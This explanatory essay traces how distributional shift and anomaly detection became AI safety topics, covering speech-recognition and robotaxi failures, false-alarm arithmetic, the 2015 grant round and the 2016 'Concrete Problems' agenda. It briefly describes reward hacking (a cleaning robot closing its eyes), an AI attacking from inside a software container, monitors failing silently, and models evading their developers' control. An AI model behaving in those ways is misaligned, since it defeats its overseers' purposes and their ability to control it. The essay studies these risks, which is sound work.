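# How distributional robustness and anomaly detection came to be framed as AI safety problems

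## Distributional shift, anomaly detection and the kinds of harm called safety problems

Distributional robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep performing acceptably when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. Anomaly detection means flagging abnormal inputs, behavior or internal states. Both are ordinary engineering concerns. For example, a bank wants its voice assistant to work over a bad phone line, and a factory wants to catch the occasional defective part. Since 2015, researchers and grantmakers have also listed robustness and anomaly detection among the problems of AI safety, a field best known for the concern that very capable systems might escape human control.

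Developers build a machine learning system by collecting examples of its task instead of writing out rules. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples are mostly right. The training distribution is the pattern of what is common, rare or absent in the examples. In use, the system's inputs come from a deployment distribution, and a difference between the two is called a distributional shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings. A person copes easily with the change of style, but the classifier's accuracy drops because it was trained only on photographs.

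### From clean audio to a noisy street

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates distributional shift with speech recognition. A recognizer trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its wrong transcripts. Some of the researchers had seen this in systems they trained themselves.

The effect persists in current systems. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognizers for a voice assistant at the British bank NatWest. The researchers recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending in a quiet setting, then artificially degraded the recordings so that only the sound differed between versions. Word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, was 6.0% on the clean recordings, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with background noise, 12.9%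 over a simulated phone line and 20.0% with other voices talking over the customer. It reached 28.6% when device and compression distortions were combined with a quieter voice.

A good score on familiar data gives little warning of this. According to *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), most speech recognizers now beat the human baseline on the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. But word errors by the Whisper models in that study rose almost linearly as the test audio became less like LibriSpeech. Hallucinations, or fluent text with no basis in the recording, rose as well.

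There are two broad types of distributional shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look or sound different but the right answers stay the same, so the system should still answer. A chair in a painting, for example, is still a chair. In a semantic shift, an input fits none of the system's categories, so the system should decline to classify it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier that receives a selfie. Researchers mostly use covariate shifts to test robustness and semantic shifts to test detection, so the two literatures often study different events even though they share a vocabulary.

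### Coping, noticing and responding

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system under distributional shift to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly. They treated what it should do after detecting trouble as a further problem. These three abilities are distinct, because a system can have one without the next.

Engineers improve performance on unfamiliar inputs mainly by training on a wider range of inputs. In speech recognition, they mix noise of many kinds and volumes into the training audio, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes, or they train on huge and varied collections of real recordings. Both methods cover only the conditions that somebody thought of or happened to collect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its software on November 6, 2026, after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times in five weeks. *Waymo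 Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a few days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The company recalled over 4,400 vehicles.

Two mistakes from the NatWest test show why noticing failure deserves attention separate from avoiding it. The recognizers sometimes transcribed "60 days" as 6 or 16 days, and the assistant then gave a confident answer about the wrong period. Another speaker's question about spending at Tesco came out as "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the assistant gave no answer. Haq and colleagues regard the second outcome as better, even though the transcript was more garbled, because the customer can see that something went wrong and try again.

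A system also needs to respond sensibly to the hazards it detects. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported a software defect in 3,791 robotaxis. On higher-speed roads, a car might slow down and then drive into standing water. If it slowed because of the water, the software had detected the hazard but lacked a sensible response.

Too much caution can also cause failures. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted the checks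 early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking for help is the standard advice for an uncertain machine, but it assumes that the machines will not all need help at once.

### Anomaly detection, calibration and adversarial robustness

Three technical terms recur in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

Anomaly detection starts with a decision about what counts as normal. In Yang and colleagues' example of a "not-hotdog detector", hotdogs are defined as normal, so steaks, rice and cats are all anomalies. The detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold misses fewer anomalies but flags more normal inputs. When "normal" means the training data, the task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that Yang and colleagues trace to 2017. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection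 in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) proposes that if horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty, but it notes that some researchers use such terms interchangeably.

A system is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A system that is right on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. That requires discrimination, the tendency of successes to get higher confidence than failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent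 Reliability*, measured both in 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running them as agents that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Good calibration on one distribution may also not carry over to another. As Amodei and colleagues had observed, a speech recognizer whose confidence is accurate on clean audio may be badly overconfident in the street.

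Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has built to cause errors, as opposed to natural disturbances such as street noise. Because an attacker searches for the disturbance that does the most damage, researchers begin a test by fixing a threat model, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe as an account of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, adversarial audio produced more hallucinated text than any natural shift did, so good performance in ordinary noise is weak evidence about performance under attack.

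### Why most alarms can be false

A detector only has to flag unfamiliar inputs, not find the right answer for them, but most of its alarms can still be false when anomalies are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalies but wrongly flags 5% of the normal inputs. It catches 95 anomalies and raises 4,995 false alarms (5% of 99,900), so only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

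The same detector would look excellent on a laboratory test set with 100 anomalies and 100 normal inputs, where it would raise 100 alarms, 95 of them real. The results differ only because anomalies are much more common in the test set. Where anomalies are rare, catching all 100 would raise the share of real alarms to just 2.0%. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate more than fiftyfold, from 5% to about 0.095%, without missing any more anomalies.

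Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for computer security. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each touching ten records. Even if a detector never missed and wrongly flagged only one normal record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson worried most about the person receiving the alarms. He took studies of operators in power stations and mills to suggest that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. He also cites a 1948 text for the advice that burglars should tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

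How much the false alarms matter depends on how much delay or disruption each check causes. The detector in the example reduces the number of inputs to inspect from 100,000 to 5,090, and anomalies are about 19 times as common among those as in the full set. That helps if a second automatic test can easily sort the inputs that remain. A voice assistant that asks a customer to repeat a question delays them by a few seconds, but a car waiting at a junction blocks the road. In the San Francisco outage, the dark signals were real and there were still too many requests to answer in time, so this calculation about false alarms doesn't apply.

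### A faulty product, an accident and a catastrophe

Statisticians and engineers studied shifts and anomalies long before anyone called them AI safety problems. Computer security researchers were building anomaly detectors in the 1980s. Liu and colleagues still base one of their definitions on a statistician's earlier account of covariate shift, and Amodei and colleagues borrowed freely from econometrics and research on change detection. The safety framing added a claim about harm, a term that covers events of very different sizes.

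Product errors are at one end of the range of harms. The NatWest assistant that adds up 6 days of spending instead of 60 may mislead a customer, and the bank has a commercial reason to fix it. Product reliability means dependable performance on tasks like this, which customers notice and companies will pay for.

Errors of the same sort do more damage in a critical system. Amodei and colleagues imagined a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody reviews it, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it misjudges a region's need for electricity. They called such events accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that arises from the poor design of an AI system. The definition specifies the cause of the harm but not its size, so it covers a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase as well as the overloaded grid. Companies also have some commercial reason to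 prevent such harms. Wilkins reports that Waymo lost access to California's freeways because of its trouble with closed lanes.

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and its extreme, existential form is extinction or permanent loss of human control. Legal thresholds are much lower. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts as catastrophic the risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the dangers the act covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

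Official taxonomies sometimes group small harms with large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides malfunctions into reliability challenges, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The grouping makes sense because neither requires a user with bad intentions, but it is much less clear whether the same research helps against both.

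Amodei and colleagues pointed out that safety checks often depend on trained systems, and that such checks can fail silently on data unlike their training data. If people rely on automatic monitors to oversee powerful systems, a monitor that fails this way in a new situation is dangerous at any scale.

However, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, agrees with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face recognizer can be used to persecute people, and flying can be safe despite unreliable weather forecasts because pilots train for surprises. Rabanser and colleagues, whose subject is reliability, warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Distributional shift can itself cause a similar failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which a system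 stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Better performance on unfamiliar inputs could make such a system more effective at pursuing that goal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, and they oppose the habit of reserving the name for catastrophic risk. On their definition, making a voice assistant less likely to mislead bank customers can count as safety research. This is a reasonable way to define the field, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether making products more reliable and critical systems less prone to accidents also makes a catastrophe less likely. Grantmakers have had to decide what to fund without knowing the answer.

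## Robustness in the first AI safety grants, 2015 to 2017

Grantmaking for AI safety research at universities began with the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 8,000 people signed it, including the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, the founders of DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to control superintelligent systems. The letter was mild enough for people with such different views to sign. It recommended research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as making AI systems do what we want them to do.

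The research topics were in an attached document of the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which first circulated with the letter. It used "robustness" much more broadly than distributional robustness. A system was robust if people could count on its benefits, and four areas of computer science contributed to that. Verification meant proving that a system meets a formal specification, and validity meant ensuring that a system doesn't behave badly even though it meets its specification. Security meant keeping intruders out, and control meant letting people intervene once the system was running. The document covered these four areas twice, first for near-term systems such as self-driving cars and then for future systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

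The discussion of validity covered distributional shift implicitly, without giving it a separate heading. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behavior satisfies certain requirements". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm because the requirements are wrong or the assumptions are false. The requirements are wrong, for example, when a robot vacuum told to collect as much dirt as possible keeps dumping out the dirt and collecting it again. Distributional shift is a failure of the second type, because the usual assumption for a learned system is that new data resemble the training data.

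In the long-term half, Russell and colleagues asked how a system's learned versions of human concepts would generalize in "radically new contexts". They hoped that reliable concepts could help define the tasks and limits of very capable systems, and they noted that little work existed. They discussed anomaly detection separately, under long-term security, as a way to help researchers notice an attack from inside if they had to keep a possibly dangerous AI system in a software "container". Such a detector would monitor the AI's behavior, whereas the detectors in most OOD research monitor a system's inputs. The institute's longer list for applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, included a section on tripwires for the same purpose.

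### Two early views of unreliable AI

Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford when he signed the letter. In an essay from the same year, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015), he asked whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge and, separately, whether it deserves extra precautions on top of that. He answered yes to the first question and tentatively yes to the second.

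Robustness belonged to the first question. Steinhardt complained that machine learning models were fragile, and cited a program that labeled names in text. Its accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. He thought such problems were badly neglected. But he reserved the second question for global catastrophic risks, which affect a large fraction of the world's population. He wrote that a system that harmed a few people would create a legal liability but perhaps shouldn't motivate a major effort.

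His catastrophic scenarios were cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, a powerful system with too narrow a goal, sudden mass unemployment, and dependence on systems that nobody understands. Of these, only malfunctioning weapons are a clear case of ordinary unreliability. He then proposed five lines of research to reduce long-term risk: learning human values, learning from incomplete supervision, formal verification, transparency, and forecasting. Robustness to distributional shift wasn't one of them, though he said the list was incomplete. He argued that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which it can detect and correct, but that a system may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. This argument helps explain the omission.

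Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was much more skeptical about catastrophe. In March 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) quoted him as saying that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work". He considered the idea of self-aware machines exterminating humanity more science fiction than fact. He worried about mistakes in high-stakes uses and about cyberattacks, and wanted systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

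Dietterich developed the technical side of this view in his 2016 presidential address, later published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He distinguished "known unknowns", which a system's model represents as uncertain, from "unknown unknowns", which the model leaves out. He pointed out that nobody can list every condition for a car to start, because the list would have to include the absence of a potato in the tailpipe. Even if a complete model were possible, it would need enormous amounts of training data, since error tends to rise with a model's complexity and fall with the amount of data. So every AI system has to act on an incomplete model.

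Dietterich added that optimization makes this worse. The best plan according to a model often lies at the edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. He was thinking of power grids, stock trading, surgical robots and weapons, but the argument doesn't depend on the application, and would also apply to a very capable system that optimized hard using a flawed model of the world. The same research could therefore appeal to people who worried about superintelligence and people who thought it was science fiction, and in 2015 people from both groups supported it.

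### Money for 37 projects

After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied to the first round, and the institute chose 37. Up to $6 million of Musk's pledge could go to that round. Open Philanthropy, a young grantmaker set up by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

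Published totals for the round differ. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives "about $7 million", which fits the two contributions' total of $7,186,000. The $11 million in the headline covers the whole program, including $4 million that the institute kept for later. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million for the first round. The $7 million is probably what the funders planned to spend, and the $6.5 million what the institute awarded. It issued multi-year grants one year at a time, so the totals could change.

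The projects ranged from economics to the control of autonomous weapons. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a strategy and policy center at Oxford. Dietterich's and Percy Liang's projects on robustness and failure detection together received $455,160, about 6% of the planned total. Open Philanthropy named "robustness to context changes" and calibration among the directions it found most promising, but with low confidence. It thought nobody could yet know which research would matter for advanced AI, and it valued the round partly for drawing established academics into a new field.

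The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, was somewhat under-represented.

### Dietterich's alarm for unfamiliar objects

Dietterich received $200,000 to help AI systems cope with unknown unknowns. According to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), his team planned to build on conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The method measures how poorly the input fits known examples of each label and drops any label whose fit is unusually poor. With a suitable cutoff, the set contains the right label 95% of the time, provided new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. The team wanted to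 add an anomaly score so that an input unlike every known class would leave the set empty. The system would then act cautiously and ask a person for help.

In the first year, the team tested the existing method without this addition. It worked very well on familiar classes but failed on new ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, assigned objects from new classes to familiar ones with high confidence. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, made this worse when the data covered only the same classes. A neural network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles made similar mistakes on icons from the computer game NetHack.

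The project's main result, in 2018, was a method for setting a detector's alarm threshold. The team used a large unlabeled sample of the inputs a system receives in use and an estimate of how many of them are unfamiliar. Engineers can't set the threshold by counting missed detections, because they have no labeled examples of objects that nobody anticipated.

The method uses subtraction to estimate how many unfamiliar objects score above a threshold. Suppose that cars record 10,000 objects, of which an estimated 10%, or 1,000, are unfamiliar. If 20% of the familiar objects in the training data score above the threshold, about 1,800 of the 9,000 familiar objects in the sample should too. If 2,790 objects in the sample score above it, the other 990 must be unfamiliar, so the threshold catches 99% of the unfamiliar objects. With enough data, the team could guarantee such a detection rate with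 high probability, even if the engineers had overestimated the share of unfamiliar objects.

This guarantee covers missed objects but not false alarms. In the example, about 65% of the alarms (1,800 of 2,790) are false. The guarantee also requires the unlabeled sample to be representative of what the system will encounter. A company can collect such a sample by driving on highways around the world, but nobody can collect one for a situation that has never occurred. The result is more useful for cars and other widely used systems than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

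Dietterich presented detection with guarantees again in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), where he listed Dan Hendrycks, later an author of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", among his student collaborators. He was still reporting on anomaly detection in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), by then with deep learning.

### Liang's worst cases and silent failures

Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $255,160. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, writes that Liang's proposal started from the observation that learning algorithms tacitly assume they will be used in conditions similar to those they were trained in. When the assumption fails, the system often gives no sign of it.

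The first part of his plan was minimax optimization, which means choosing the model whose worst result is least bad. For example, a car company might be choosing between two vision systems. System A misidentifies 2% of objects in clear weather and 30% in fog, while system B misidentifies 5% in clear weather and 9% in fog. If 95% of the training data show clear weather and the rest show fog, A has the lower average error, at 3.4% against 5.2%. Ordinary training would favor A, but minimax optimization favors B because B's worst error rate is 9% and A's is 30%. A company whose customers mostly drive in sunshine might well prefer A, so this kind of robustness can conflict with average product quality. It also protects only against conditions that the designers included in the range of possibilities.

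The second part aimed to have systems learn why an answer is correct, since a pattern that fits the training data may not hold elsewhere. The third was a set of tests that would run while a system was in use, detect broken assumptions and trigger a reasonable fallback.

Two papers from 2016 came out of this work. In the first, Liang's group built a system that answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the training examples agree, and otherwise abstains. Its answers are guaranteed to be correct under certain modeling assumptions, including that one of the candidate rules is right. The group showed that the system worked on a standard set of questions about US geography.

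In the second paper, Steinhardt and Liang presented a method for estimating a model's error rate on new data without labels. For example, suppose three equally accurate judges answer yes-or-no questions, do better than chance, and make their mistakes independently. If each pair agrees 82% of the time, each judge must be right 90% of the time, because two such judges are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. The method is attractive for distributional shift because labels are usually missing when a system enters a new setting. However, if fog causes all three judges to make the same mistakes, they will agree and look accurate.

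In a later interview about the project, Liang put more emphasis on explaining a model's predictions by tracing them back to its training examples. He still wanted systems to recognize their limits, and said that if someone asks how many painkillers to take, "I don't know" is a better answer than a dangerous guess.

### From the review panel to the 2016 agenda

Three of the people behind the 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had ties to the grant round. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed these ten would probably not have advanced without him. Paul Christiano had a grant to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if consulted. Steinhardt had one for a summer program on rationality, and the round also supported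 his workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, held in New York on June 23, 2016.

Participants at the workshop discussed how to train classifiers that resist attacks, how to handle mistaken models and how to test systems with deliberately corrupted data. Dietterich and Liang both listed the workshop among their grant activities. Kumar credits both men with the same sentence, which says that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions, so it should probably count as one favorable opinion.

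Also in June 2016, Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano and Steinhardt, published their agenda, which listed distributional shift as one of five problems. The grant round may have helped, since it gave their small network money and a place to meet, but the network already existed. Christiano and Steinhardt had both signed the open letter, and Steinhardt had thanked Christiano, Liang and several members of Open Philanthropy's staff for comments on his 2015 essay.

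### Open Philanthropy's review of April 2017

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its $1,186,000 had achieved. The review was fairly critical, though it was not independent. Daniel Dewey, one of the review's two main contributors, had co-written the priorities document and helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the text before publication.

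| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Projects by people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway |
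| 2 | A rationality training center and its summer program, both likely to be valuable |

The groups Open Philanthropy described cover 29 of the 37 projects, leaving eight without a description. Only the 13 projects in the first two groups combined clear promise for AI safety with a good case that the funding round had made a difference. Open Philanthropy said it had not studied the projects in depth. It mostly avoided naming them, so readers can't tell how it rated Dietterich's or Liang's.

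It separately reviewed about eight projects that had fallen below the funding line before it contributed. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole round, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. These counts measure activity, but they give little evidence of whether anyone worked on a different problem because of the grant.

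Open Philanthropy's main and growing concern was about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continue with work they would have done anyway. It contrasted these with attempts to solve open problems in "AI control or reliability", so it did not object to reliability as a goal.

Dietterich's project shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a grant changed what researchers did. His team already worked on anomaly detection, and during the grant it rebuilt its own benchmark, partly because reviewers had criticized an earlier draft of a journal paper. That work looks like a continuation of existing research, but the tests on new classes and the 2018 guarantee addressed the problem he had described in his proposal. Open Philanthropy's worry was whether the money changed anything. Even if it did, the new work on reliability could matter only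 for products and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

The round's ideas also reached a government funder. On August 28, 2015, the US National Science Foundation announced in a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) that it intended to support research on "self-monitoring and self-assessing intelligent systems" through an existing program called Robust Intelligence. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had pressed for language similar to the institute's own call for proposals. It understood that the program's director had approached him partly because of the open letter, but it didn't know whether the grant competition had played any role. It also suspected a link with an explainable AI program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence. It concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over government research calls than it had expected.

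## Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016

On June 21, 2016, six researchers released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Three of the six had ties to the 2015 grant round. The paper reviewed existing research on accidents and proposed experiments that other machine learning researchers could start immediately.

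Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Negative side effects occur when the robot's objective leaves out something people care about. For example, it might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. Reward hacking occurs when the robot satisfies its objective in a way that defeats the purpose, such as closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. Scalable oversight is the problem of behaving well when correct feedback takes too much effort to give often, so the robot can't ask about every object before throwing it away. Safe exploration means learning without disastrous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means recognizing an unfamiliar environment and behaving sensibly there. A robot that learned its job on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in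 an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts these problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. In distributional shift, the objective is right, and the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were accurate, but it learned those beliefs from unsuitable data.

### Two distributions, p0 and p*

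In the formal version, a model learns from data drawn from one distribution, p0, and is then used on data from a possibly different one, p*. Each data point pairs an input x, such as a recording, with a correct output y, such as its transcript. Developers usually have many labeled examples from p0 and few or none from p*. The goal is a model that often performs well on p* and can detect when it performs badly.

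Suppose, for example, that a speech recognizer is trained on recordings that are 99% quiet and 1% noisy, while customers' recordings are half quiet and half noisy. It gets 2% of quiet recordings wrong and 30% of noisy ones. Its error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%, on data like its training data, but 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%, or 16%, in use. Its accuracy on each kind of recording is unchanged, but noisy recordings are now 50 times as common. Testing on held-out training data would not reveal the higher error rate.

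Amodei gave a real example in an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. Google's photo software had labeled Black people as gorillas, which he blamed partly on training data that showed mostly white people. He thought the software should have recognized that the input was unfamiliar and been very careful about choosing a label. A system can achieve this second half of the goal even when it can't find the right answer.

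### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting tries to correct for the shift by making some training examples count more than others. It assumes a pure covariate shift, where the right answers for each input stay the same, so p0(y|x) = p*(y|x). Each training example gets the weight w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x), which is large for inputs that are much more common in use than in training.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) gives the short derivation. The average error in use is the sum, over all inputs, of p*(x) × error(x). Multiplying and dividing by p0(x) turns this into the sum of p0(x) × w(x) × error(x), where w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x). This is the average weighted error on the training distribution. If developers have enough customer recordings to work out the weights, they can therefore estimate the error rate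 on those recordings, and even train a new model for them, without transcribing any.

| | Quiet | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training recordings | 99% | 1% |
| Share of customers' recordings | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each training recording | about 0.5 | 50 |
| Number in a sample of 1,000 training recordings | 990 | 10 |
| Total weight in the sample | 500 | 500 |

The ten noisy recordings count as much as the other 990 combined. If the recognizer gets three of the ten wrong, as expected, the estimated error rate is the correct 16%. Each additional mistake among the ten raises the estimate by five percentage points. There is a 15% chance that the recognizer gets at most one of them wrong, giving an estimate of about 6% or less, and a 15% chance that it gets five or more wrong, giving an estimate of about 26% or more. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from ten of the 1,000 recordings.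 Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of such estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless p0 and p* are close.

Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted recordings that would give the same precision. Here it is about 40, or 4% of the sample. Maia Polo and Vicente use a bound on the gap between a model's estimated and true error. With a 4% effective sample, that bound is about five times as large as it would be without any shift.

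Several shifts at once reduce the effective sample size much further. Suppose unfamiliar accents also go from 1% of the training recordings to half of the customers' recordings, independently of the noise. The same 1,000 recordings then have an effective sample size below two. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that using more input features can never increase the effective sample size in the long run, and they recommend reducing the number of features before computing weights. If some kind of recording never occurs in the training data, p0(x) is zero and no weight can make up for its absence.

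Later experiments found a separate problem with using the weights to train large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while making one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but after enough training most weights made no visible difference. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example, so it never has to get one example wrong to get another right. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.

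Byrd and Lipton assigned weights by class, so their results bear only indirectly on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found an effect early in training, but found little difference in its own tests of covariate shift, possibly because the data were unsuitable. Developers can still use weights to estimate the error of a finished model.

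Amodei and colleagues' more basic objection to the covariate shift assumption was that developers can't test it. Suppose a diagnostic system learned from patient records in an ordinary winter and is then used during a flu epidemic. The same cough is now more likely to mean flu, so p(y|x) has changed. Developers would need diagnoses to detect the change, but unlabeled records contain only symptoms. The system could therefore go wrong without anyone noticing, which Amodei and colleagues considered particularly worrying for safety.

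### Assumptions that are weaker or easier to check

Developers would not need weights if one of their possible models was right for all inputs. The best model for p0 would then also be the best for p*, and they would only need enough data to find it. Very large neural networks might come close to meeting this condition. But a finite amount of data can only identify fairly simple models, and the correct one may be more complicated.

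A generative model describes how the outputs give rise to the inputs, in this case how diseases cause symptoms. Developers can assume that the share of patients with each disease, p(y), changes, but that each disease keeps causing the same symptoms, so p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that every patient has either a cold, which makes 40% of people cough, or flu, which makes 80% cough. If 60% of the new patients are coughing, the developers can work out without any new diagnoses that half of the new patients must have flu. If 90% are coughing, no mixture of colds and flu can explain it, so the developers know that an assumption is false.

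This ability to reveal its own mistakes is the main advantage of the generative approach, but the approach is very sensitive to errors in the model. If flu really makes only 70% of people cough, then 60% coughing means that two thirds of the patients have flu. The developers would still conclude that half do, and would not be able to tell from the data that they were wrong. A model of sounds or images needs many more such assumptions than a model of coughs.

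Amodei and colleagues saw promise in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and none about the rest. They gave the example of a linear regression, y = w·x + v, in which the error v averages zero at every value of x but can otherwise follow any pattern. A grid operator might assume that demand for electricity rises by a fixed amount per degree, plus an error of this type. If so, with enough data the operator can find an amount per degree that will still be right in a hotter year. But if demand climbs faster once people turn on their air conditioners, a line fitted to mild days will underestimate demand in a heat wave. Econometricians had developed many methods of this kind, but Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether they could handle complex tasks, or would only work in simple situations or give overly cautious predictions.

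Unsupervised risk estimation, which includes Steinhardt and Liang's comparison of several judges, models only the system's mistakes. A speech recognizer can't produce a good transcript of a language that is new to it, but the method would still succeed by reporting a very high expected error rate. It could thus handle very large shifts, where importance weighting can't. It still needs an assumption about the mistakes, such as that the judges are independent.

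### Varied training and cautious action

Developers can also train a model on several distributions, hoping that if it does well on all of them, it will do well on a new one. Amodei had found that this worked for speech recognition. In the earlier example, the company could record more customers in noisy places until noisy recordings made up 50% of its training data instead of 1%. Because nobody can record every condition, Amodei and colleagues recommended testing such models on data very different from any of the training sets. They still wanted the model to detect inputs that its training hadn't covered.

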